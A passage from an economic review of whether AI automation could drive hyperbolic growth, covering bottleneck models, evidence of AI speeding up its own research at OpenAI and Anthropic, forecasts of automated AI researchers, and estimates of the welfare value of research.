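| 0 | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 1 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 5 | 13% | 46% | 63% |
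| 10 | 13% | 83% | 95% |

With realistic bottlenecks, 13% would be only a starting point. AI would have to take over most human work within about five to ten years, or sooner if its own growth sped up.

Automation might speed up by itself. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), producing goods generates data, which improves the machines already in use and helps them take over new tasks. Unlike machines, data do not wear out. This is enough to produce a singularity even when tasks substitute poorly and extra data bring steeply diminishing returns. But what machines learn in one group of closely related industries may do little to help automation elsewhere, so the early gains could be very uneven.

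### Automation at its historical pace

Jones and Tonetti build a model around these bottlenecks and calibrate it to the past 70 years of US automation. Firms give a task to machines once that becomes cheaper than employing people. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the gain comes later, as machines keep improving faster than people. In the model, machines in US private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If automation had stopped in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would have been lost.

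With their elasticity of 0.3, automating part of the economy raises output much less than one might expect. If machines become infinitely good at some tasks while the tasks that make up a share $s$ of spending stay as they are, output rises by a factor of $s^{1/\rho}$, the same formula as for a scarce resource earlier.

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Thinking work that people could do on a computer might account for a third of the economy, but making it infinitely productive would raise output by only about 19%. These results assume a low elasticity of substitution between tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise by 50%, and with 0.75 it would more than triple.

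The full model also includes research, which uses the same goods and services as the rest of the economy, so automating production automates research too. Jones and Tonetti simulate one future in which machines keep improving at their historical rate, and another in which machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry. They use $\Phi$ to measure the strength of the feedback, and growth is hyperbolic if $\Phi$ exceeds 1.

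| | Historical rate | Computer-industry rate |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Feedback strength, $\Phi$ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Economic growth | 2.5% in 2075 | almost 10% in 2040 |
| Date of singularity | none | around 2060 |

These results assume that automation eventually reaches almost every task. If 3% of tasks always needed people, growth would eventually fall to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. But if automation continued at its historical rate, that future would look the same as the others for the next 75 years. Data from the coming decades might therefore not show whether the economy was heading for explosive growth or stagnation.

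The historical simulation depends heavily on how fast machines took over tasks, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti used an AI research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines began to do them. If automation went half as fast as the tool estimated, the machines' minimum lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### Bottlenecks inside the laboratory

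Bottlenecks can also hold back research itself. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress. The results depend on how many research tasks machines can do, how well they do them, and how much slow tasks hold up the rest.

In the short run, a 1% improvement in machines speeds up research by 1% times the machines' share of the laboratory's budget. If machines take half of the budget, research becomes 0.5% faster. But that share shrinks as machines improve, because the laboratory spends more of its money on the tasks that still need people.

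The next table applies the formulas to a laboratory where machines can do half the tasks and $\rho = -1$. At first, machines cost as much as people for the same work.

| Machines' cost advantage | Speed of research | Share of budget spent on machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 50% |
| 2 times | 1.4 | 41% |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 24% |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 9% |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 0% |

Making machines ten times better at the tasks they can already do more than doubles the pace of research, but further improvement, however large, can't double it again. Letting machines do more tasks helps far more, as it did with the ceilings on output discussed earlier. If machines can do 90% of the tasks, research can run at up to 100 times its original speed.

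The model covers a single laboratory or field and omits the effect of higher output on research budgets, so it can't show whether growth would be hyperbolic. It does cast doubt on using the same ratio for software, hardware and general research, because the share of tasks that machines can do may vary widely between fields. Research that needs clinical trials or large physical experiments may speed up much less than research that is mostly writing and testing code.

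*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar limit in a model of the US economy up to 2030, with an elasticity of 0.5. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. Faster research contributes very little to this growth, raising output per worker by well under 1%, because physical tasks still hold it back.

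In this scenario, almost all the growth comes from AI doing existing work more cheaply, so very fast growth is not by itself evidence that research is driving it. But Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so their model cannot produce a singularity. They think their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound.

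### Could software accelerate by itself?

Software could avoid some of these bottlenecks, because AI systems can write and test programs without waiting for new factories. But the multi-sector condition puts fully automated software research exactly on the threshold, so a small error in its ratio can change whether the model predicts acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration alone at about 50%. It gives about 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for chip production.

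Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition that researchers can check before automation is complete. Software progress sustains its own acceleration if

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{help from AI} \times \text{gain in AI ability} > 1$$

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first term at about 1, because the efficiency of AI software and the resources spent on improving it have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5 with ability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The condition holds if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive, since $1/6.5 \approx 0.15$. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and they think the figure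 is rising.

This comparison is very uncertain. One cited estimate is that software efficiency rises tenfold a year rather than threefold. That would lower the required figure to about 7%, so the observed 9% would be enough. But laboratories have greatly increased the computing power they use for AI coding assistants. If research resources have grown faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the required figure is higher.

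Even if the condition held, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so AI can at most double the code's speed. Rapid progress on the easiest parts of AI research could therefore end when the harder parts become the bottleneck.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes such a limit in its model. The results depend on how much full automation speeds up research at first, how quickly further improvements get harder, and how far software is from its maximum efficiency. Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that automated research would produce, within one year, more than three years' worth of AI progress at the current pace.

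That would transform the AI industry but might not raise incomes much. In an invented example, software becomes 10,000 times more efficient before reaching its limit, while chips stay the same. With 5% of production and general research automated, the simplified model implies that output would eventually only about double. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at the rest of the economy's work. A software explosion would support the welfare case mainly if it helped machines take over many other tasks.

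### Bottlenecks or the speed of automation?

Jones and Tonetti attribute the slow acceleration in their model to bottlenecks. A blog post, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), argues that the real disagreement is about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks, because the severity of the bottleneck hardly matters once people are no longer causing it.

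A formula from Jones and Tonetti makes it possible to compare the two explanations:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{h + \dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g_Y}$$

Here $h$ is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity, $x$ is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and $g_Y$ is output growth. The calibration sets $h$ to 0.5% and $g_Y$ to 3%. This makes $\Phi$ about 1 at the historical automation rate of 1.7% a year and about 2 at the computer industry's rate of 4%.

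Raising the elasticity from 0.2 to 0.5 would increase the automation term by 60%, while moving from the historical automation rate to the computer industry's would increase it by about 135%. Among models with realistic bottlenecks, the speed of automation therefore seems to matter more than the elasticity, and it is also harder to predict. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at the tasks that growth requires, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. In Charles Jones's more recent simulation of the fast case, growth reaches 13% by 2040.

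The elasticity is decisive in two other cases. As it approaches 1, the automation term grows without limit, which is why Davidson and colleagues can get a threshold as low as 13% by assuming no bottlenecks. If some tasks always need people, the elasticity determines how high income can eventually rise.

Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour that mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. Elasticities this low make the 13% threshold too optimistic for the whole economy. The estimates don't rule out hyperbolic growth, because they all come from a period when machines took over people's tasks slowly.

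### From thresholds to dates

Knowing the exact threshold would not be enough to predict when rapid growth will arrive, because the threshold determines only whether $p$ is above 1, while the date depends on the exact value of $p$ and on the initial growth rate. At $p = 1.1$, the singularity is 1,000 years away if growth starts at 1% a year and ten years away if it starts at 100%.

At the historical rate of automation, the economy in Jones and Tonetti's model is below the threshold. Its growth rate would eventually approach 19% a year, but so slowly that it is still only 2.5% in 2075. In their fast case, the feedback is twice as strong as the threshold requires, but the singularity still takes about 40 years. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, the total is only 1.32, on a different scale, but the singularity comes within six years because AI software and hardware start out improving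 much faster than the economy grows.

The date also depends on investment. Building chip factories and power stations takes time, and investors have to expect a good enough return. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes these decisions in one simulation. It links the computing power available for AI to the share of tasks that AI can do, calculates how much the economy invests, and makes rapid expansion more expensive. Users enter their own assumptions and see how output changes over time, so the main result is not a single threshold or forecast. This makes *GATE* better suited to questions about timing than a condition for the very long run is.

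These models still depend on an assumption about how AI's ability to do people's work will improve. The calculation of the 13% threshold treats the automated share as given, and Jones and Tonetti infer its future path from the past. If AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did, their simulation will be far too slow. But a singularity within six years is very unlikely if physical work and the research that depends on it prove hard to automate, even if AI does all software research.

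## What has been observed and forecast since 2025

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, the effect should appear first inside the companies that build it. Their researchers already rely on coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. For this to raise living standards, faster research tasks have to make AI improve sooner, better AI has to speed up research in other fields, and that research has to raise output per person. There is far more evidence about the AI companies than about the later steps.

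### Do researchers get more done?

One of the few randomised trials found that AI slowed programmers down. Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the trial in early 2025, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. Those tasks took 19% longer, although the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

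The trial was small and its tools are long out of date, but it still shows that self-reports can be unreliable. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers would have thought they needed 80 minutes with it when they needed 119, overestimating their speed by about half.

Much of the evidence on newer tools comes from companies' own records, which have no control group. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

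These figures reflect both better agents and changes in how people use them. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures understate the agents' improvement if staff now delegate harder work, and overstate it if staff have learned to pick tasks that suit agents.

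OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, so each person is about 1.7 times as productive.

Staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a much higher figure. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. More objectively, Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that this implies each researcher is more than twice as productive. Productivity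 rose less than the amount of code because people write more code when it takes less effort, including code they would not have bothered with before.

AI does worse when it has to run a whole project. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after trying them on poor data, and they left more than half of their budget for running AI models unspent. The sample was tiny, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers they were judging.

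METR tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each further 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 of human work, so $10,000 of human work would yield roughly 4%. With up to $10,000 each, the two best AI models tested achieved gains of 1% and 1.5%. Newer models have since overtaken both.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such gaps are typical. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in everyday work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's figures partly support this, since its agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. But laboratories mostly use AI as an assistant, which can save a lot of time even if it cannot finish a project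 alone.

### Is AI itself improving faster?

METR looked for the combined effect of all this assistance in an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that progress on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

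METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If this means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, rather than twice.

Even the staff's claim of a 12-fold gain is compatible with a doubling. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

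The estimate depends on which models and tests METR includes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's own caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid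 Slowdown Calls* (2026).

OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the same index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024, although the two periods overlap.

AI progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an earlier acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers had changed several things within a few months, including how they trained models and how much computing power the models used to answer. One index, based on a coding test that allowed few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

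Higher spending is another possible cause of the acceleration. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month. That would be $600,000 over 250 working days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but agent use and the supply of computing power had both risen. Investors can produce the same acceleration for a few years by spending more, even if progress does not feed back into research.

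Even if the growth rate of AI capability really doubled within a year, very different futures could follow. Suppose that a year ago AI capability, measured on a scale where percentage growth is meaningful, was growing at a rate of 1, and that it is now growing at a rate of 2. The table shows three ways this growth could continue.

| Months from now | One-off jump | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
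|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 11 | 2 | 3.8 | 24 |
| 12 | 2 | 4 | infinite |

On a hyperbola, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before growth becomes infinite. If the rate doubled over the past year, one year is therefore left, whatever the value of $p$. If it rose only 1.3-fold, more than three years are left, and if it tripled, six months. METR's uncertainty covers that whole range, and the dates are valid only if growth is hyperbolic. Six months from now, the highest and lowest paths in the table would still differ by only a factor of two, less than the present uncertainty about the acceleration.

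### OpenAI's pretraining data

A second kind of evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. The usual measure of error is the loss, or log-perplexity:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A lower loss means better predictions, and $e^{-L}$ is a kind of average of those probabilities.

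In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, so the average probability of the correct token has risen from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterward, about seven times as fast.

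This is the sharpest acceleration in the recent data, but OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation. OpenAI does say that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The pseudonymous researcher gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once.

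The earlier figures fit that explanation. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the whole period of roughly four years, the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76, an average of about 0.06 a year. The recent rate is less than three times that average, which means much of the sevenfold difference comes from slow progress in the preceding years.

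Mowshowitz also mentions a possible measurement problem. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not adjust for the change, the data understate the earlier progress and exaggerate the break.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's capability index.

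| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Capability rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss broke its earlier trend while Epoch AI's and METR's capability indexes did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain this mismatch, METR's researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers.

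A sevenfold acceleration in the decline of loss therefore doesn't mean that ability improved seven times faster. The figure could also understate progress. Some of any text is impossible to predict, so loss can't fall below a certain minimum, whose value is unknown. Pachocki expects that as loss approaches this minimum, smaller reductions will bring larger gains in intelligence.

### Mathematics and biology

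Better AI has clearly sped up some research outside AI. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results began with the model whose loss was about 0.76. In October 2026 the company posted solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*.

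These are real discoveries, but a proof raises output only if somebody uses it to make something better or cheaper. That may take decades or never happen. Mathematics is also unusually easy to speed up, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check many results.

In the multi-sector model described earlier, if mathematics made up 1% of general research and AI did all of it, this would add only about 0.005 to a sum that has to exceed 1 for hyperbolic growth. The effect would be larger if new theorems led to much better algorithms. Pachocki thinks a similar surge of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

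AI has sped up some of the computing in biology. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, mostly in that field, in which scientists used agents to repair or rewrite old programs. One new program checks a large set of genetic data in 15 minutes, down from over 15 hours. Another, which matches fragments of genetic code to their place in a genome, gave the same result as the original program in more than 99.8% of test cases.

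The agents could not reliably tell whether their work was scientifically correct, so much of the human effort moved from writing code to checking it. Saving computing time may also do little to shorten a whole study. If a study needs 1,000 hours of laboratory work and analysis, saving 15 hours of computing shortens it by 1.5% at most. The gain is much larger for projects that run the same analysis thousands of times.

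### Output per person

National statistics are a poor place to look for the early stages of the loop. Suppose that yearly productivity growth normally varies by about 1.5 percentage points around its average. To distinguish a lasting rise from chance at the usual standard of two standard errors, economists would need about:

- 36 years of data for a rise of half a point;
- nine years for a rise of one point;
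- one year for a rise of three points.

If AI doubled the pace of all research, and productivity growth rose from 1% to 2% as a result, it could take nine years to be reasonably sure that growth had risen. Doubling the pace of AI research alone would have a much smaller effect unless the improved AI spread to other work.

The steady US growth described earlier rules out a large acceleration so far, but not the start of a small one. A few years of faster growth wouldn't be enough to show that research was driving an acceleration, because building data centres counts as investment and raises measured output immediately, even if the computers never speed up research.

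### What forecasters expect

Recent forecasts mostly concern the automation of AI research, and some have already proved too low. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and gets a similar result, with Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and possibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March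 2028, and says it met its previous target of an automated research intern by September 2026.

Other methods give later dates. In February 2026, Kwa used an eight-parameter model to predict that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. Naam expects forecasts based on benchmarks to keep overestimating progress, because between June and October the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied.

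None of these dates is a forecast of income, which also depends on how soon automation spreads beyond the AI companies.

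## What reaching high incomes sooner is worth

The value of extra research today depends on when incomes might take off, whether the research would change that date, and how much people would gain if it did. This section starts with the gain because it is easier to calculate.

### The value of an advance

Let $u(t)$ be humanity's wellbeing per year, $t$ years from now, and let $T$ be the date when humanity's future ends. If everything moves forward by $\tau$ years, people at date $t$ live as they would otherwise have lived at date $t+\tau$. The total gain is

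$$\int_0^T u(t+\tau)\,dt - \int_0^T u(t)\,dt = \int_T^{T+\tau} u(t)\,dt - \int_0^{\tau} u(t)\,dt \approx \tau\,[u(T) - u(0)]$$

The two paths differ only in that humanity skips $\tau$ years at today's level and gets $\tau$ extra years at the final level. Ord derives this result in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* by comparing the areas under the two curves, and points out that the shape of the path in between makes no difference. The length of the future matters only because a longer future may reach a higher final level.

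On the example path, income ends at 1,000 times today's level, which under log utility raises each person's utility by $\ln 1000 = 6.9$ units. Moving the path one year earlier is therefore worth 6.9 units per person, the same as about ten doublings of income for a year.

This result does not depend on growth being hyperbolic. An economy growing at a steady 1% a year would take about 690 years to reach the same ceiling, but a one-year advance would be worth just as much, provided humanity lasted that long.

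Acceleration starts to matter once future wellbeing counts for less than present wellbeing. With a discount rate of $r$ a year, the value of a small advance is

$$\tau\int_0^{\infty} e^{-rt}\,\frac{du}{dt}\,dt$$

Each rise in wellbeing now counts according to the date when it happens. Faster growth brings the rises closer, so discounting shrinks them less.

| Discount rate | One-year advance, steady 1% growth | One-year advance, example path |
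|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.2% | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 1.4 |

At a discount rate of 2%, an advance is almost three times as valuable on the hyperbolic path as on the steady one.

### Does later research respond?

The formula applies only if the whole path moves. Whether one burst of research can do that depends on what happens to research afterwards.

Suppose the world spends 2% of its output on research and raises that to 3% for one year. Research effort that year is 50% higher. If progress rises in proportion, technology ends the year half a year ahead of where it would have been. With 1% annual growth, incomes are then 0.5% higher than they would have been.

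If the gain doesn't change the amount of research done in later years, the percentage gain fades in proportion to $A^{-\beta}$, as described earlier. But if research effort depends on the technology already reached, for instance because output pays for the machines that do research, the economy follows the same path it would have followed anyway, but permanently half a year ahead.

On the example path, the two assumptions give very different results. The table uses $\beta = 2.4$, the value in Davidson's main estimate, and assumes income is proportional to productivity.

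| Years from now | Income gain if later research is fixed | Income gain if later research responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 90 | 0.002% | 5% |
| 99 | almost nothing | 100% |

A half-year lead raises income by a growing percentage as growth speeds up. A year before the singularity, income doubles in six months, so a six-month lead makes people twice as rich. If later research is held fixed, the same acceleration eliminates the gain, because technology advances so quickly that a few extra discoveries long ago make no difference.

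Over a few decades of ordinary growth, whether the percentage gain in income lasts or fades hardly matters. Clancy's *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* considers a single year in which the US economy grows by 2.1% instead of 2%, which brings later incomes forward by about 18 days. The average American would earn another $90 a year for the 25 years until retirement, or $765 billion in total across 340 million people. If medical progress also ran 5% faster that year, life expectancy would rise by another 1.8 days. Clancy's constant $90 is reasonable even if the percentage gain fades. With productivity growing by 1% a year, the percentage gain would shrink by about 2.4% a year, but incomes would grow by 2%, so the gain in dollars would stay nearly the same.

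The truth is probably somewhere between the two assumptions. An extra discovery can increase later research. Davidson gives the example of early research on solar panels, which may have made it worthwhile for private firms to start their own research sooner. Faster growth in poorer countries also increases research, because countries spend more on it as they get richer. But an extra discovery can also reduce later research. If funders support only projects above a certain standard, funding a promising project now leaves one fewer to fund later. Davidson therefore makes no adjustment in either direction.

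There is also an important intermediate case, in which research effort follows a fixed schedule until some key technology arrives and responds to technology after that. What counts then is the size of the lead when the key technology arrives. If $R$ is yearly research effort and progress is proportional to it, then

$$\text{lead at arrival} = \text{lead today} \times \frac{R_{\text{today}}}{R_{\text{arrival}}}$$

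Davidson notes that a six-month lead shrinks to three months if research effort has doubled by then. If effort grows by 4% a year for 30 years, the lead shrinks to about eight weeks.

The lead would shrink much faster in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the resources spent on improving AI software have roughly tripled each year. If that continued for three years regardless of what researchers discovered, half a year of extra work at today's scale would bring the key technology forward by only about a week. If investors instead raise their spending in response to each new result, the lead could remain half a year. Much of the welfare case depends on which of these scenarios is closer to the truth.

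*Aggregate Implications of Innovation Policy* (Atkeson and Burstein, 2011) studies subsidies for innovation that cost about 1% of output each year. In its model, which covers several standard theories of growth, the effect on output over 20 years is small enough to mistake for an ordinary business cycle, so national statistics can't easily show how much the subsidies improve welfare. The welfare gain may still be substantial, because the effects build up over very long periods. Its size depends on how strongly productivity growth responds at first and how much past discoveries help or hinder later research.

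### Davidson's main estimate

Davidson's main estimate cautiously assumes that later research stays fixed. It begins with a simple example in which the world spends about $2 trillion a year on research and frontier productivity grows by 1% a year. Spending an extra $20 billion increases research by 1% for one year, so productivity grows by 1.01% that year. Everyone's income is then 0.01% higher from that year on. Under log utility, 50 years of this benefit for 8 billion people is worth as much as raising 400 million people's incomes by 10% for one year.

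Giving the $20 billion away would do exactly as much good in this example. The money is enough to give $50 each to 400 million people, and $50 is a 10% rise for someone living on $500 a year.

The full estimate replaces the example's shortcuts with a year-by-year simulation. Its main assumptions are:

- $\lambda = 0.75$ and $\beta = 2.4$, so each doubling of productivity makes new ideas about five times as hard to find;
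- world population rises from 7.9 billion to 11 billion by 2100 and then stays there;
- research spending rises from 2.3% of world output to 30% over about 600 years;
- the discount rate is 0.2% a year, to allow for a disaster such as human extinction that would prevent the benefits.

In the simulation, an extra dollar of research is worth 21 times as much as a dollar of consumption for someone on the world's average income of about $10,000. Davidson multiplies this by 0.7 because some discoveries never spread to the whole world, by 0.4 because formal research deserves only part of the credit for productivity growth, and by 1.5 to account for capital deepening. This reduces the 21 to about 9.

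The 0.4 is the least certain of the three. Davidson attributes a quarter of growth to people moving into jobs that suit them better, based on a study of the US workforce, and 55% of the rest to research, based on its share of total innovation costs in a survey of firms in 28 countries.

Open Philanthropy defines 1X as the good done by giving a dollar to someone with an income of $50,000 a year. Under log utility, a dollar is worth five times as much to someone on $10,000, so the estimate for research comes to about 45X. A dollar given to someone on $500 a year is worth 100X. Open Philanthropy's tentative minimum for grants in global health and wellbeing was 1,000X.

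Research is therefore a good use of money by most standards, but less than half as good as giving cash to the very poor. Davidson thinks the comparison somewhat favors research, since it counts centuries of benefits from research but only the immediate benefits of cash. But 45X is an average, and a funder who could pick unusually good projects, or persuade a government to admit more skilled immigrants, might do much better.

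### The alternative scenarios

Davidson also made rough estimates for futures in which growth doesn't fade. These estimates use the 50% rise in research effort described above, which costs 1% of output and initially raises income by 0.5%. The table shows the value of this spending relative to consuming the money, before the three corrections.

| Scenario | First 100 years | First 500 years |
|---|---|---|
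| Growth fades (simplified main estimate) | 22 | 38 |
| A rising share of people do research | 15 | 15 |
| Ideas stop getting harder to find | up to 50 | up to 250 |
| Population keeps growing | up to 50 | up to 250 |
| A new technology sustains 1% growth | about 50, or much more | about 250, or much more |

In the first row, the gain is 0.5% for 15 years, 0.25% for the next 30, and 0.125% for the 60 after that, so each stage adds 7.5 percentage-point-years of income. In the second row, extra researchers keep growth steady, so the gain halves every 15 years and the total never exceeds 15 percentage-point-years. More research in the future makes today's research less valuable, unless today's research causes it.

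The third and fourth rows both reach 250, but for different reasons. If ideas stop getting harder to find, the 0.5% gain never fades. If population keeps growing, the gain fades, but the number of people who enjoy it doubles each time the gain halves.

Davidson finds the third row very implausible. The data imply that a new idea takes 41 times as much effort as in 1930. If this were entirely because research institutions have got worse, and not because ideas have become harder to find, restoring the old institutions would raise productivity growth to about 40% a year.

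Only the technology in the last row could lead to a singularity. The figures of 50 and 250 are for a technology that arrives immediately and only keeps growth at 1%. They would be lower if it arrived later, and could be far higher if it also made growth accelerate, but Davidson didn't calculate how much higher.

### Research in 1800

Davidson once estimated the value of moving the whole path forward, for the year 1800. Research then took up perhaps one twentieth to one thirtieth of the share of the economy it does today. Davidson assumes the equivalent of a million researchers, so one more researcher working for a year would have moved technology ahead by a millionth of a year, or about 30 seconds.

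The calculation assumes that everything afterwards, including the growth of population and research, also happened 30 seconds (about a millionth of a year) earlier. Average income rose from about $700 in 1800 to $9,600 today, or about 27 successive rises of 10%. For the billion people alive in 1800, a millionth of a year at today's average income is worth as much as 10% more income for 27,000 people for a year. Corrections for duplicated effort, partial credit and discoveries that don't spread reduce this to 7,100 people.

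The same amount of research today is worth a 10% rise for only about 70 people, so research in 1800 was roughly 100 times as valuable. Davidson expects the true multiple to be higher, because the calculation leaves out the extra people alive today and any future growth.

Part of the gap exists because research was scarce in 1800, and part because the calculation lets later research increase in response. Davidson treats the two periods differently because early successes persuaded people that research was worth paying for, and more food meant more people. Today, most governments and firms already believe in research, and higher output no longer leads to larger families. If machines made higher output lead to more research again, the method Davidson used for 1800 would again be the right one.

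### Are the returns to research higher than Davidson assumes?

Economists often report a social rate of return, which is the extra yearly output that society gets from adding a dollar to its accumulated research. In Davidson's model it is

$$\frac{\lambda g_A}{s} = \frac{0.75 \times 0.4\%}{2.3\%} \approx 13\%$$

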